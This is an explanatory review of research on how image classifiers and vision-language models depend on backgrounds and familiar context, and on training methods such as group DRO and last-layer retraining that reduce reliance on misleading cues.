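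The 35% is the share of ordinary photographs that the network classified correctly until the object was pasted onto a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needed the original background to classify these photographs correctly. The 35% is probably too high, because pasting alone causes some errors. In the first row of the table, accuracy is 32 points lower with random backgrounds than with ordinary photographs, but it is already 12 points lower with backgrounds from the same class. The share that depends on a suitable background is therefore probably nearer 20%.

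The background led the network to a wrong answer in only about 3% of ordinary photographs, and the network avoided those errors when the background was random. Background therefore helps far more often than it hurts, as long as conditions stay the same.

### What does it cost to ignore the background?

Networks can also be trained on the random-background pictures, which Xiao and colleagues call MIXED-RAND. The backgrounds are unrelated to the label, so they don't help a network predict it. Training on these pictures raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5% and lowered accuracy on backgrounds alone to about 15%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 86.0% to 73.2%, which nearly doubled the number of errors.

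Most of the 12.7-point loss seems to come from training on cut-out objects, and less than 2 points from making the background uninformative. The network in the second row of the table also trained on pasted pictures, but with backgrounds that still matched the class, and it scored only 75.0% on ordinary photographs. Better cut-outs, or a mixture of pasted and ordinary photographs, might avoid much of the loss.

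The network trained on the larger set of ordinary data was more accurate than the MIXED-RAND network on both random backgrounds and ordinary photographs. It still had a large background gap, so it would lose accuracy in a shop with unusual surroundings, though it would start from a higher accuracy.

### Animals in front of a new camera

Wildlife camera traps provide a more natural test than pasted pictures. A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when it senses heat or movement, so its background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the framing.

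For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. They repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to the animal.

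| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping removed most of the surroundings and roughly halved the difference in errors between familiar and new locations. This doesn't prove that the surroundings caused half of the difference, because cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture. Some background also remains inside the crop, and the lighting and camera angle still differ. In relative terms, cropping didn't help, since errors more than doubled at new locations with or without it.

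Adding more pictures from the same ten locations barely improved accuracy at new locations, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a class needed 10,000 training examples to have the same error rate at new locations as a class with 500 examples had at familiar ones.

The same thing could happen with a camera above a shop shelf. An installer who tests the system on new days but with the same cameras could underestimate its error rate at the next site. In this experiment, the error rate was 19% with the same cameras and 41% at new sites.

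Locating an animal proved easier than identifying it. The score for finding animals, which reflects both missed animals and false alarms, fell only from about 77% to 71% at new locations. A sensible response is to locate animals first and then classify them. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, propose using a general animal detector everywhere, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from each new region. *WildIng* (2026) tests recognition across regions using the Southwest pictures and others from the African savanna.

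### An elephant in the living room

Even if the room stays the same, a new object in it can change how a system labels the others. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. They used object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

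Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted objects into 29 images, trying many positions in each. At 20.6% of the positions, the boxes for the original objects no longer matched well, with an average overlap below one half. But the pasted object often covered part of something else. When they counted only positions where it covered nothing, the figure fell to 4.5%, or 22.4% under the strictest criterion, which also counts tiny movements of a box. Pasted objects can therefore affect the boxes of objects they don't cover, but most of the disruption came from hiding other objects.

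The researchers also describe a detector that labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box made no difference, but blacking out the background inside the box as well changed the label to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Both the pixels beside the cat and those further away had affected the label.

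Pasted objects also have unnaturally sharp edges, which could explain some of the errors. Copying an object to another place in its own photograph caused similar mistakes, so unfamiliar combinations are not the whole explanation. Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is interference between the features of an object and those of its surroundings, but they don't test this against the alternatives.

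In one informal trial, Google's text recognition read a sign as "dog bi" when a keyboard was pasted into one part of the image and as "La Cop" when it was pasted into another, although the keyboard was far from the sign both times. If such effects are common, a legible product name on a package may not fully protect a classifier from clutter, but a couple of pictures can't show how common they are.

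Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* suggests that people avoid such mistakes because they notice when a scene is confusing and look again. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a second pass that concentrates on the object. Neither source tests the idea, but later researchers have tried something similar.

### Right outline, wrong label

*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a misleading background causes errors in an object's outline or in its label. The paper studies segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel and so draws the object's outline.

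One dataset, Waterbirds, combines pictures of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. The other consists of ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. In the balanced version of each training set, the background was unrelated to the type of animal. In the biased version, 95% of the pictures had the expected pairing, such as cats indoors and dogs outdoors. Every test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background.

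The table shows what happened to the pixels that belonged to an animal. In each cell, the first figure is for balanced training and the second is for biased training.

| Dataset and network | Correct animal | Wrong animal | Missed as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 91.6% → 83.4% | 5.7% → 12.6% | 2.6% → 4.0% |
| Birds, transformer | 91.5% → 87.1% | 6.1% → 10.0% | 2.4% → 2.9% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 80.6% → 77.4% | 8.4% → 11.6% | 11.0% → 10.9% |
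| Cats and dogs, transformer | 90.1% → 88.3% | 2.5% → 3.3% | 7.4% → 8.3% |

For the birds, biased training mostly increased the share of pixels with the wrong label, but the networks still found nearly all of each bird. A neat outline is therefore poor evidence that the label is right. The result for cats and dogs is weaker. Achara and colleagues tried four training methods on each network, and wrong labels became more common in six of the eight cases and less common in two. With only 500 test photographs, some of these changes could be due to chance.

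The researchers also replaced the background with a uniform colour at test time. Networks with biased training still mislabelled more bird pixels than those with balanced training, although the difference was smaller than when only the background was visible. This suggests that biased training also affected how the networks interpreted the bird itself, so removing the background afterwards may not correct all the errors.

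In the opposite test, Achara and colleagues covered the bird with a uniformly coloured patch of the same shape and left the background visible. The networks still found the bird's outline, which the researchers take as evidence that the background alone reveals where the bird is. But the patch also reveals where the bird is, so the test provides little evidence about the background.

Without labels, an operator can still look for pixels where the probabilities of the two animals are nearly equal. Achara and colleagues scored images by averaging this uncertainty over each predicted animal. Wrong labels were concentrated among the images with the highest scores, but after biased training they also appeared at lower scores. The score can help someone choose which images to check, but a low score doesn't guarantee a correct label.

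### Suppress the background, or use it separately?

Some training methods, such as MIXED-RAND, address these failures by making classifiers ignore the background. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue that this also discards useful information. Their example is a spectacled bear with its facial markings partly hidden, which is easier to recognise in its habitat. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong.

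Their alternative, RCOR, classifies the object and the whole photograph separately, then chooses between the two answers. It works in three steps.

1. A detector draws boxes around possible objects, without naming them, and gives each box $k$ a score $w_k$ for how much it looks like an object. The highest score is $w_1$.
2. The classifier labels each cropped box with a confidence $p_k$, and the whole photograph with a confidence $p_F$. The method selects the crop with the largest product $w_k p_k$.
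3. It uses that crop's label if $w_k p_k > w_1 p_F$, and the label for the whole photograph otherwise.

Suppose a shampoo bottle lies on a car seat. The detector gives the bottle a score of 0.6 and a seat-belt buckle 0.4. The classifier labels the bottle "shampoo" with 70% confidence and the buckle "buckle" with 90%. Multiplying each score by the matching confidence gives 0.42 for the bottle and 0.36 for the buckle, so the method selects the bottle. If the classifier labels the whole photograph "engine oil" with 65% confidence, the method compares 0.42 with $0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.39$ and chooses "shampoo". At 80% confidence, it would choose "engine oil", because $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$.

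The example shows a weakness of the method, which chooses between the answers by softmax confidence. Hein and colleagues found that this confidence can be high even when the answer is wrong.

Janouskova and colleagues tested the method with a small ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet and with SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model. The table gives the accuracy for the whole photograph, the selected crop, and the two combined.

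| Test photographs | ConvNeXt: whole / crop / combined | SigLIP 2: whole / crop / combined |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% / 82.2% / 83.4% | 82.1% / 77.2% / 82.4% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% / 89.2% / 90.0% | 92.0% / 91.0% / 92.6% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% / 77.6% / 77.7% | 82.4% / 83.0% / 84.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% / 39.3% / 37.9% | 60.7% / 59.4% / 64.0% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because classifiers failed on it | 10.4% / 30.0% / 25.6% | 60.9% / 64.6% / 65.9% |
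| Hard ImageNet, where object and background are closely linked | 81.3% / 76.4% / 81.3% | 74.4% / 57.3% / 73.1% |

The ObjectNet scores are lower than those of the best models reported earlier, probably in part because the models here had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The combination usually did about as well as the better of the two separate answers, and often did better. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come simply from combining two predictions. A much simpler method, cropping every photograph to its centre, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet to 37.5%, almost as high as the combination's 37.9%. Both kinds of cropping enlarge the object as well as removing background, so the improvement doesn't show that background was the problem. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, the centre crop reached only 13.8%, so finding the object mattered there.

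Background helped classifiers on one specialised dataset and misled them on another. Fungi grow in particular surroundings, so the background helps to identify them. A ConvNeXt trained on crops scored 45.0% on fungi, compared with 47.6% for the whole photograph and 48.2% for the two combined. In Spawrious, a collection of artificial dog pictures, each breed has a typical background in training that changes in testing, which makes the background thoroughly misleading. The crop scored 94.3% on this dataset and the whole photograph 37.9%, while the two combined scored 83.0%, 11 points below the crop alone.

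Janouskova and colleagues say the main limitation is finding the right object. The method did not improve accuracy on Hard ImageNet or with very large supervised models. Accuracy on Hard ImageNet did improve when they used the correct label to locate the objects, but a classifier in use doesn't have that label. Shop shelves could be especially difficult because a picture with dozens of similar bottles has no obvious main object.

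The evidence favours keeping the two answers separate when the surroundings are sometimes informative, and relying on the object alone when the surroundings are likely to mislead. Which applies depends on what has changed. If a customer photographs a familiar bottle on a car seat, the object is the better guide. If the maker redesigns the bottle but the shop keeps it on the same shelf, the shelf may be more reliable than the package. The shelf can help identify the bottle as shampoo, but it can't distinguish mint from coconut if the two stand side by side. None of these studies tested a redesigned product in familiar surroundings, so how much the shelf would help is unknown.

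## Do models trained on web-scale data escape the problem?

Many of the networks misled by changed backgrounds were trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. CLIP and its successors were trained on far larger ones, which probably show the same objects in many more designs and settings. Their training therefore gives them less basis for treating one design or one room as typical.

Training on web-scale data seems to solve the problem only partly. The best CLIP-type models now do well on ObjectNet, but CLIP was still less accurate on household objects from lower-income families, and none of the 190 models in the grocery test reached 80% accuracy.

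### Effective robustness

A model can do better on unfamiliar images because it is more accurate on all images, or because it loses less accuracy when conditions change. *Effective robustness* is meant to capture only the smaller loss. It is a model's accuracy under a distribution shift minus the accuracy that its ordinary test score would predict:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = a_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(a_{\text{test}}(f)\big)$$

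Here $a_{\text{test}}$ is model $f$'s ordinary test accuracy, $a_{\text{shift}}$ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and $\beta$ is a line or curve fitted to the results of standard models. The prediction is possible because models that do better on one test set usually do better on another, as Recht and colleagues found with their new ImageNet photographs.

In an invented example, standard models with 70% test accuracy score 40% on redesigned products, and those with 80% score 52%. A straight line through these points predicts a score of 46% for a model with 75% test accuracy. If a new model with that test accuracy scores 60% instead, the 14-point difference is its effective robustness.

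Suppose a rival model has a test accuracy of 90% and scores 64% on the redesigned products. The line predicts 64%, so the rival's effective robustness is zero. A shop should still prefer the rival, because it gets more of the redesigned products right. Effective robustness helps explain why a model performs well under a shift, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model.

### Why CLIP gained it

CLIP had far greater effective robustness than standard ImageNet models. Slides by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues for *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* list five improvements ranging from 6% to 74%, so the advantage depended heavily on the test.

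The cause was unclear at first, because CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways. It trained on hundreds of times as many examples, learned from text instead of a fixed list of labels, and used a contrastive loss, which compares true image-text pairs with false ones. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) created ImageNet-Captions to separate these explanations. The dataset pairs ImageNet photographs with the text that originally accompanied them on Flickr. They could then train a model on language while keeping the photographs from ImageNet.

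Fang and colleagues concluded that the size of the training set, the use of language and the loss function had little or no effect on robustness, but that switching the training data from ImageNet to YFCC, another image collection, had a substantial effect. They therefore attribute CLIP's robustness mainly to its more diverse training data, and say language is useful chiefly because it makes large training sets easier to assemble.

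So training on product descriptions would not by itself protect a shop's model from redesigns. If every description came with the same kind of front-view catalogue photograph, the model would have little variety to learn from. It is also hard to predict which kind of variety will help. *Quality Not Quantity* compared six public sources of image-text pairs and found that none was best across all the distribution shifts it tested.

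A model can also lose some of its robustness after pretraining. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that fitting a linear probe to CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs significantly reduced effective robustness on images that lack the cues that usually accompany each class. The embeddings did not change, so the loss came from the new final layer. A probe fitted to one shop's photographs might lose robustness in the same way, although the experiment used only ImageNet.

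The 89 models compared in the same paper tended to have trouble with the same classes. The average correlation between two models' losses by class was 0.69. Replacing one model with another may therefore leave the same products with the worst results.

### From one billion examples to a hundred billion

If diverse data is what matters, a natural next step is to collect more of the web. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, gathered 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. The "vision language models" they trained were CLIP-type models called SigLIP. To keep the amount of computation equal, every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model trained on the 1 billion subset went through it 100 times.

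The table gives the zero-shot error rates of the largest model.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| GeoDE | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |

On GeoDE, the set of clear photographs of 40 kinds of object from six regions, the model got about 95% right when trained on 10 billion pairs, and adding 90 billion more barely changed the result. On Dollar Street, a hundredfold increase in data reduced the error by only 2.6 percentage points. The researchers also fitted curves to the results and estimated that, with unlimited training, the error on Dollar Street would level off at about 44% for all three collections.

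Some of that remaining error may come from how the test matches 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet classes. More training data would not correct a poor match.

Extra data did not reliably narrow the income gap on Dollar Street either. The measured disparity between income levels fell from 32.5 to 29.0 for the smallest model, rose from 29.7 to 30.4 for the middle one, and hardly changed for the largest, from 32.2 to 32.1. The researchers' conclusion that scaling reduces disparity therefore holds on Dollar Street only for the smallest model. It is a fair description of the regional differences on GeoDE, where the figure for the largest model fell from 3.6 to 2.7.

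The paper's main result is a significant gain on tests of cultural diversity, but much of that gain comes from guessing where a photograph was taken rather than naming the objects in it. When the largest model did this with Dollar Street photographs, its error fell from 59.1% with 10 billion pairs to 53.7% with 100 billion. A model could even get better at this task by learning more context cues, such as how kitchens in a certain country look.

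Filtering the data can also make a model worse on some tests. The researchers used CLIP to select 5 billion well-matched image-text pairs. A model trained on these pairs did best on ImageNet and similar tests, but on tests of cultural diversity it did worse than a model trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. Filtered data also gave the best results for grocery retrieval, so a filter that suits branded goods may discard the unfamiliar objects that a model needs to learn for use in other homes.

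### Testing CLIP on unusual backgrounds

Some simple tests show that models still link an object to its usual surroundings, although diverse training data should also weaken that link. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. CLIP labelled 88.3% of water birds correctly over water and 70.1% over land. It labelled 99.1% of land birds correctly over land and 90.5% over water. The birds were pasted onto both backgrounds, so rough edges alone can't explain the difference.

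The effect can be much larger for particular objects. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), CLIP's accuracy on babies' dummies (pacifiers) dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. The researchers searched many classes and attributes for the biggest drops, so this is close to a worst case. It still matters in shops, where dummies hang in packets with no baby in view.

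In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, CounterAnimal, from ordinary photographs of 45 of ImageNet's animal classes. For each animal, one group of photographs has a common background and the other has a plausible but unusual one. CLIP models with different designs and training data all did markedly worse on the photographs with unusual backgrounds.

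ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that CLIP is more robust. Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective offers no extra protection against misleading cues, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding about the loss function. Larger models and better training data did help.

The way researchers choose test images may explain much of the contradiction. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that earlier datasets were built around the mistakes of ImageNet models, which tends to favor CLIP. CounterAnimal has the opposite problem, because its two groups depend on where CLIP did well and badly. The photographs that are hardest for CLIP will probably be less hard for a different kind of model. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds in general.

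### How much of the drop comes from the background?

Photographs with unusual backgrounds can also differ in pose, distance or lighting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues cannot explain all of CLIP's drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure how much of the drop these cues explain.

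Their four-step method relies on the way many CLIP models divide an image into small square patches and compute an embedding for each.

1. It groups patches with similar embeddings, so that the water in a photograph might form one group and the bird another.
2. It blocks the information from one group $k$ in every layer of the network, and records how far the match between image and label falls, $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$. A large fall means that the group mattered.
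3. It combines the falls into a map of the image and compares the map with outlines of the object and the background, which another program draws.
4. If CLIP's answer was wrong, the method attributes the error to the object or the background, whichever the map overlaps more. GPT-4o then judges whether the wrong label names something that looks similar, such as a cheetah instead of a jaguar.

One version of CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. The method attributed only 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the second to the background. Confusion between similar animals accounted for about 60% of errors across the dataset.

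Multiplying these figures gives the share of all photographs in which the background caused an error, about 2.0% in the common group and 3.4% in the unusual one. On this measure, the background explains roughly 1.4 points, or a tenth, of the 14.5-point loss of accuracy.

A tenth is probably too low, because the method measures how much each part of the image supports the chosen label, not how much it favors that label over another. Suppose, with invented scores, that a photograph of a jaguar on grassland matches "cheetah" at 0.31 and "jaguar" at 0.30. Blocking the animal lowers the "cheetah" score by 0.16, and blocking the grass lowers it by 0.04, so the method attributes the error to the animal. But if blocking the grass lowers the "jaguar" score by only 0.02, the scores become 0.27 and 0.28 and the answer changes to "jaguar". The grass therefore tipped the answer to "cheetah", even though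 the animal contributed more to that score. The same could happen with two similar bottles on different shelves.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled dataset, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including vehicles as well as animals, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from a beach to a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, with little change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. The editing may have damaged some of the objects, so the average probably overstates the effect of the new backgrounds.

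Using this method, the researchers attributed 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background, about twice the share for CounterAnimal. The share rose again when they made the objects smaller. The table shows five of the 18 models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Errors due to background | Accuracy, smaller objects | Errors due to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
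| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 57.6% | 15.3% | 31.8% | 28.4% |
| DataComp, ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-SO | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| DFN-5B, ViT-H at 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

A more accurate model isn't always less dependent on the background. SigLIP 2 made fewer errors than the smaller of the two original CLIP models, but the background caused errors on about 9.3% of its images, compared with 7.5% for the CLIP model. The results for small objects fit Oliva and Torralba's observation that people also use context most when an object is hard to make out. Placing a camera far from the shelf would therefore probably increase both the number of errors and the influence of the surroundings.

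The text printed on packages can also affect CLIP's predictions. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models are less affected by misleading visual cues than linear classifiers are, but handle text in images and labels with two meanings, such as "crane", less well. More detailed descriptions helped, particularly with text. The words on a package are often the best evidence of what it contains, but they could mislead CLIP when they name something else, such as a fruit on a shampoo bottle.

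### Familiar things with one part changed

Vision-language models include a language model that has learned a lot about products and brands from text. That knowledge could help a model recognise a package whose design has changed. It could also lead the model to describe the familiar version instead of the one in the picture.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing five models altered pictures of familiar things and asking neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They made the animals and logos with image generators and the other pictures with code, and people rejected unclear images. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

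| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car logos | a different number of parts, such as circles | 0.4% |
| Shoe logos | an extra stripe or curve | 17.6% |
| National flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | none in half the pictures; in the rest, the correct answer reverses | 50.9% (guessing gives 50%) |
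| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

Accuracy on the altered images averaged 17% across the seven domains, with the two kinds of logo combined. It was 100% on the unaltered versions, but that doesn't prove the models can count, because a model can answer "three" for an Adidas logo without examining the stripes.

About 76% of all answers to the altered pictures matched the familiar version. For animals, 94% of the wrong answers did. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so a model could not have memorised them, but 56% of the wrong answers about the grids still gave the number that the surrounding cells would suggest. Memorised facts therefore can't be the only cause of the errors. The models also seem to fill in a detail from the overall pattern.

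Vo and colleagues tested the effect of removing the background. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the familiar version fell from 76% to 35%. This is weaker evidence about context cues than it appears, because their "background" includes more than an object's surroundings. In a related experiment on animals, they cropped the picture to the lower half, which removed most of the animal along with the scenery. For some drawn images, they replaced the background with something very different. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the subject harder to recognise, and part from making the altered detail easier to find.

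Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy by another 4.5 points. Most packages carry their brand name, which may make it harder for a model to detect what has changed. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by only 2.7 points.

To find where in the model the information gets lost, Vo and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model that combines a SigLIP image encoder with a language model. They trained a linear probe on the image encoder's embeddings to tell pictures of four-legged mammals from pictures of five-legged ones. The probe was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for nearly all the five-legged animals.

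The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The first half is plausible, although the probe had the advantage of training on thousands of these pictures. It could also have picked up traces of editing, because an image generator had added the extra leg to the five-legged ones.

The second half is less certain. A probe on the last layer of the language model still scored 89.1%, so most of the information was still present there and the model failed to use it in its answer. The complete model also scored only 65.5% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer to rely on, so poor counting must explain some of its errors. The five large models may not share this small model's weaknesses.

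Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models they tested. Both came out in 2025, so the percentages may not apply to models released in 2026. Training also made a large difference among the 2025 models. Molmo and Moondream, which were explicitly trained to count, averaged 36% accuracy, more than twice the score of the five leading models.

### Blue strawberries

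Experiments on colour gave nearly the opposite result. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects (a blue strawberry, for example) and reversed the usual sizes of pairs such as a fly and a strawberry. They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models correctly named the altered colour in 82% to 84% of cases and the normal colour in 82% to 87%. Most errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. But the image displaced the models' general knowledge when they were asked what colour *most* strawberries are. Shown a blue one, they gave the usual colour only 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% when the picture was normal.

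Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied how the two sources of information compete inside five open models. They examined attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the input to another. They asked the models what colour each recoloured object was and what colour such objects usually are. They then switched off the heads that earlier tests had linked to the conflict, at most 2.5% to 4.8% of the total.

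When asked for the usual colour, the models without these heads switched their answer to the visible colour in 68% to 96% of cases. Answers about the visible colour changed in only 0.8% to 7.5% of cases. The researchers conclude that these models answer from the image by default, and that answers from stored knowledge depend on a few heads that override this default. A smaller test with other oddities, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, also supported this, but it used only 17 to 33 images per model.

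This account doesn't explain the failures on legs and logos, partly because Lietzow and colleagues kept only images for which a model had answered both questions correctly. If a model had answered "red" when asked the color of the blue strawberry in the image, they would have excluded that image. Their finding describes how models handle a conflict after reading the image correctly, but the models Vo and colleagues tested usually misread the image.

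### Why the tasks disagree

A recoloured strawberry is the new colour all over, so a model can get the right answer from almost any patch of it. An extra stripe covers a small part of a shoe, and the model has to find every stripe, tell them apart and count them. The logo results fit this explanation, since accuracy was far lower for cars, where the logo is usually a tiny part of the picture.

The studies also used different pictures and models. Golovanevsky and colleagues started with objects on white backgrounds, while Vo and colleagues placed their logos on realistic cars and shoes. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain, but the size of the changed detail and the difficulty of counting are enough to reconcile the two sets of results.

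Both tasks test whether a model can describe a changed detail, not whether it can name the product despite the change. If Adidas really added a fourth stripe, a model that overlooked it would still correctly label the shoe "Adidas". Ignoring a changed detail helps when the detail is irrelevant to the label. Neither Vo and colleagues' 17% nor the colour results can therefore be used to estimate how often a vision-language model would recognise a new package.

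The risk is greater when a small detail separates one SKU from another. If a maker reduces the contents of a box of tablets from 16 to 12 but keeps the design, a model may name the brand correctly and still report 16 tablets, because it associates that number with the brand. The colour experiments suggest that a model is less likely to miss a large change, such as a white label on the mint shampoo. To give the right SKU, though, it must still identify the white bottle as the mint one.

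## Which training methods reduce reliance on misleading cues?

Training on web-scale data only partly solves the problem, and few shops could repeat that training. But they can change how they train a classifier on the photographs they already have. The methods differ mainly in what someone has to know beforehand. The most demanding need a label for the misleading cue in every training photograph. Others need a small set of photographs in which the cue is uninformative, or a way to edit the cue out.

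### Training for the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study backgrounds that predict the label. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto images of forests, lakes and oceans. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds, and the same share of landbirds appear on land.

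| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly (95.0%), but it would get every picture in the two smaller groups wrong.

An ordinary ResNet-50 did better than that but had the same weakness. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. The average barely reflects this weakness because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Water birds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures, so even a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

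*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all photographs with the average loss in the worst group:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is a group, such as water birds on land, and $n_g$ is the number of training photographs in it. The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant and $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. With $\eta = 0.1$, a loss of 2 raises the weight by 22% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.05 raises it by 0.5%.

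This is not enough for a large network, which can memorise its training pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training after one pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy on Waterbirds.

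| | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

The same restrictions hurt ordinary training. A network that cannot fit every picture will fit the common ones, because they make up most of the average loss.

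Small groups are also easier to memorise, so the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 water birds on land as for the 3,498 land birds on land. With the strong penalty, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

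Much of group DRO's benefit comes simply from knowing which group each training image belongs to. With each method tuned, ordinary training reached 63.7% accuracy in the worst group and group DRO reached 91.4%. Ordinary training that sampled all four groups equally often reached 88.0%.

Group DRO can still help when the group labels are somewhat inaccurate. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. Group DRO scored 86.7% in the worst group with correct gender labels, and 78.9% when "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes replaced gender. Ordinary training scored 37.8%.

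The researchers tuned their models on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. They expect tuning to be harder without such a set, and a shop that tests on photographs of its usual shelves won't have one.

### Refitting only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used a four-step method that left most of the network unchanged.

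1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the photographs, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer, which turns the embedding into class scores.
3. Assemble a small set of photographs in which every group is equally common. The researchers kept the whole smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new final layer to the embeddings of these photographs, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The researchers did this for ten random selections and averaged the results.

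On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

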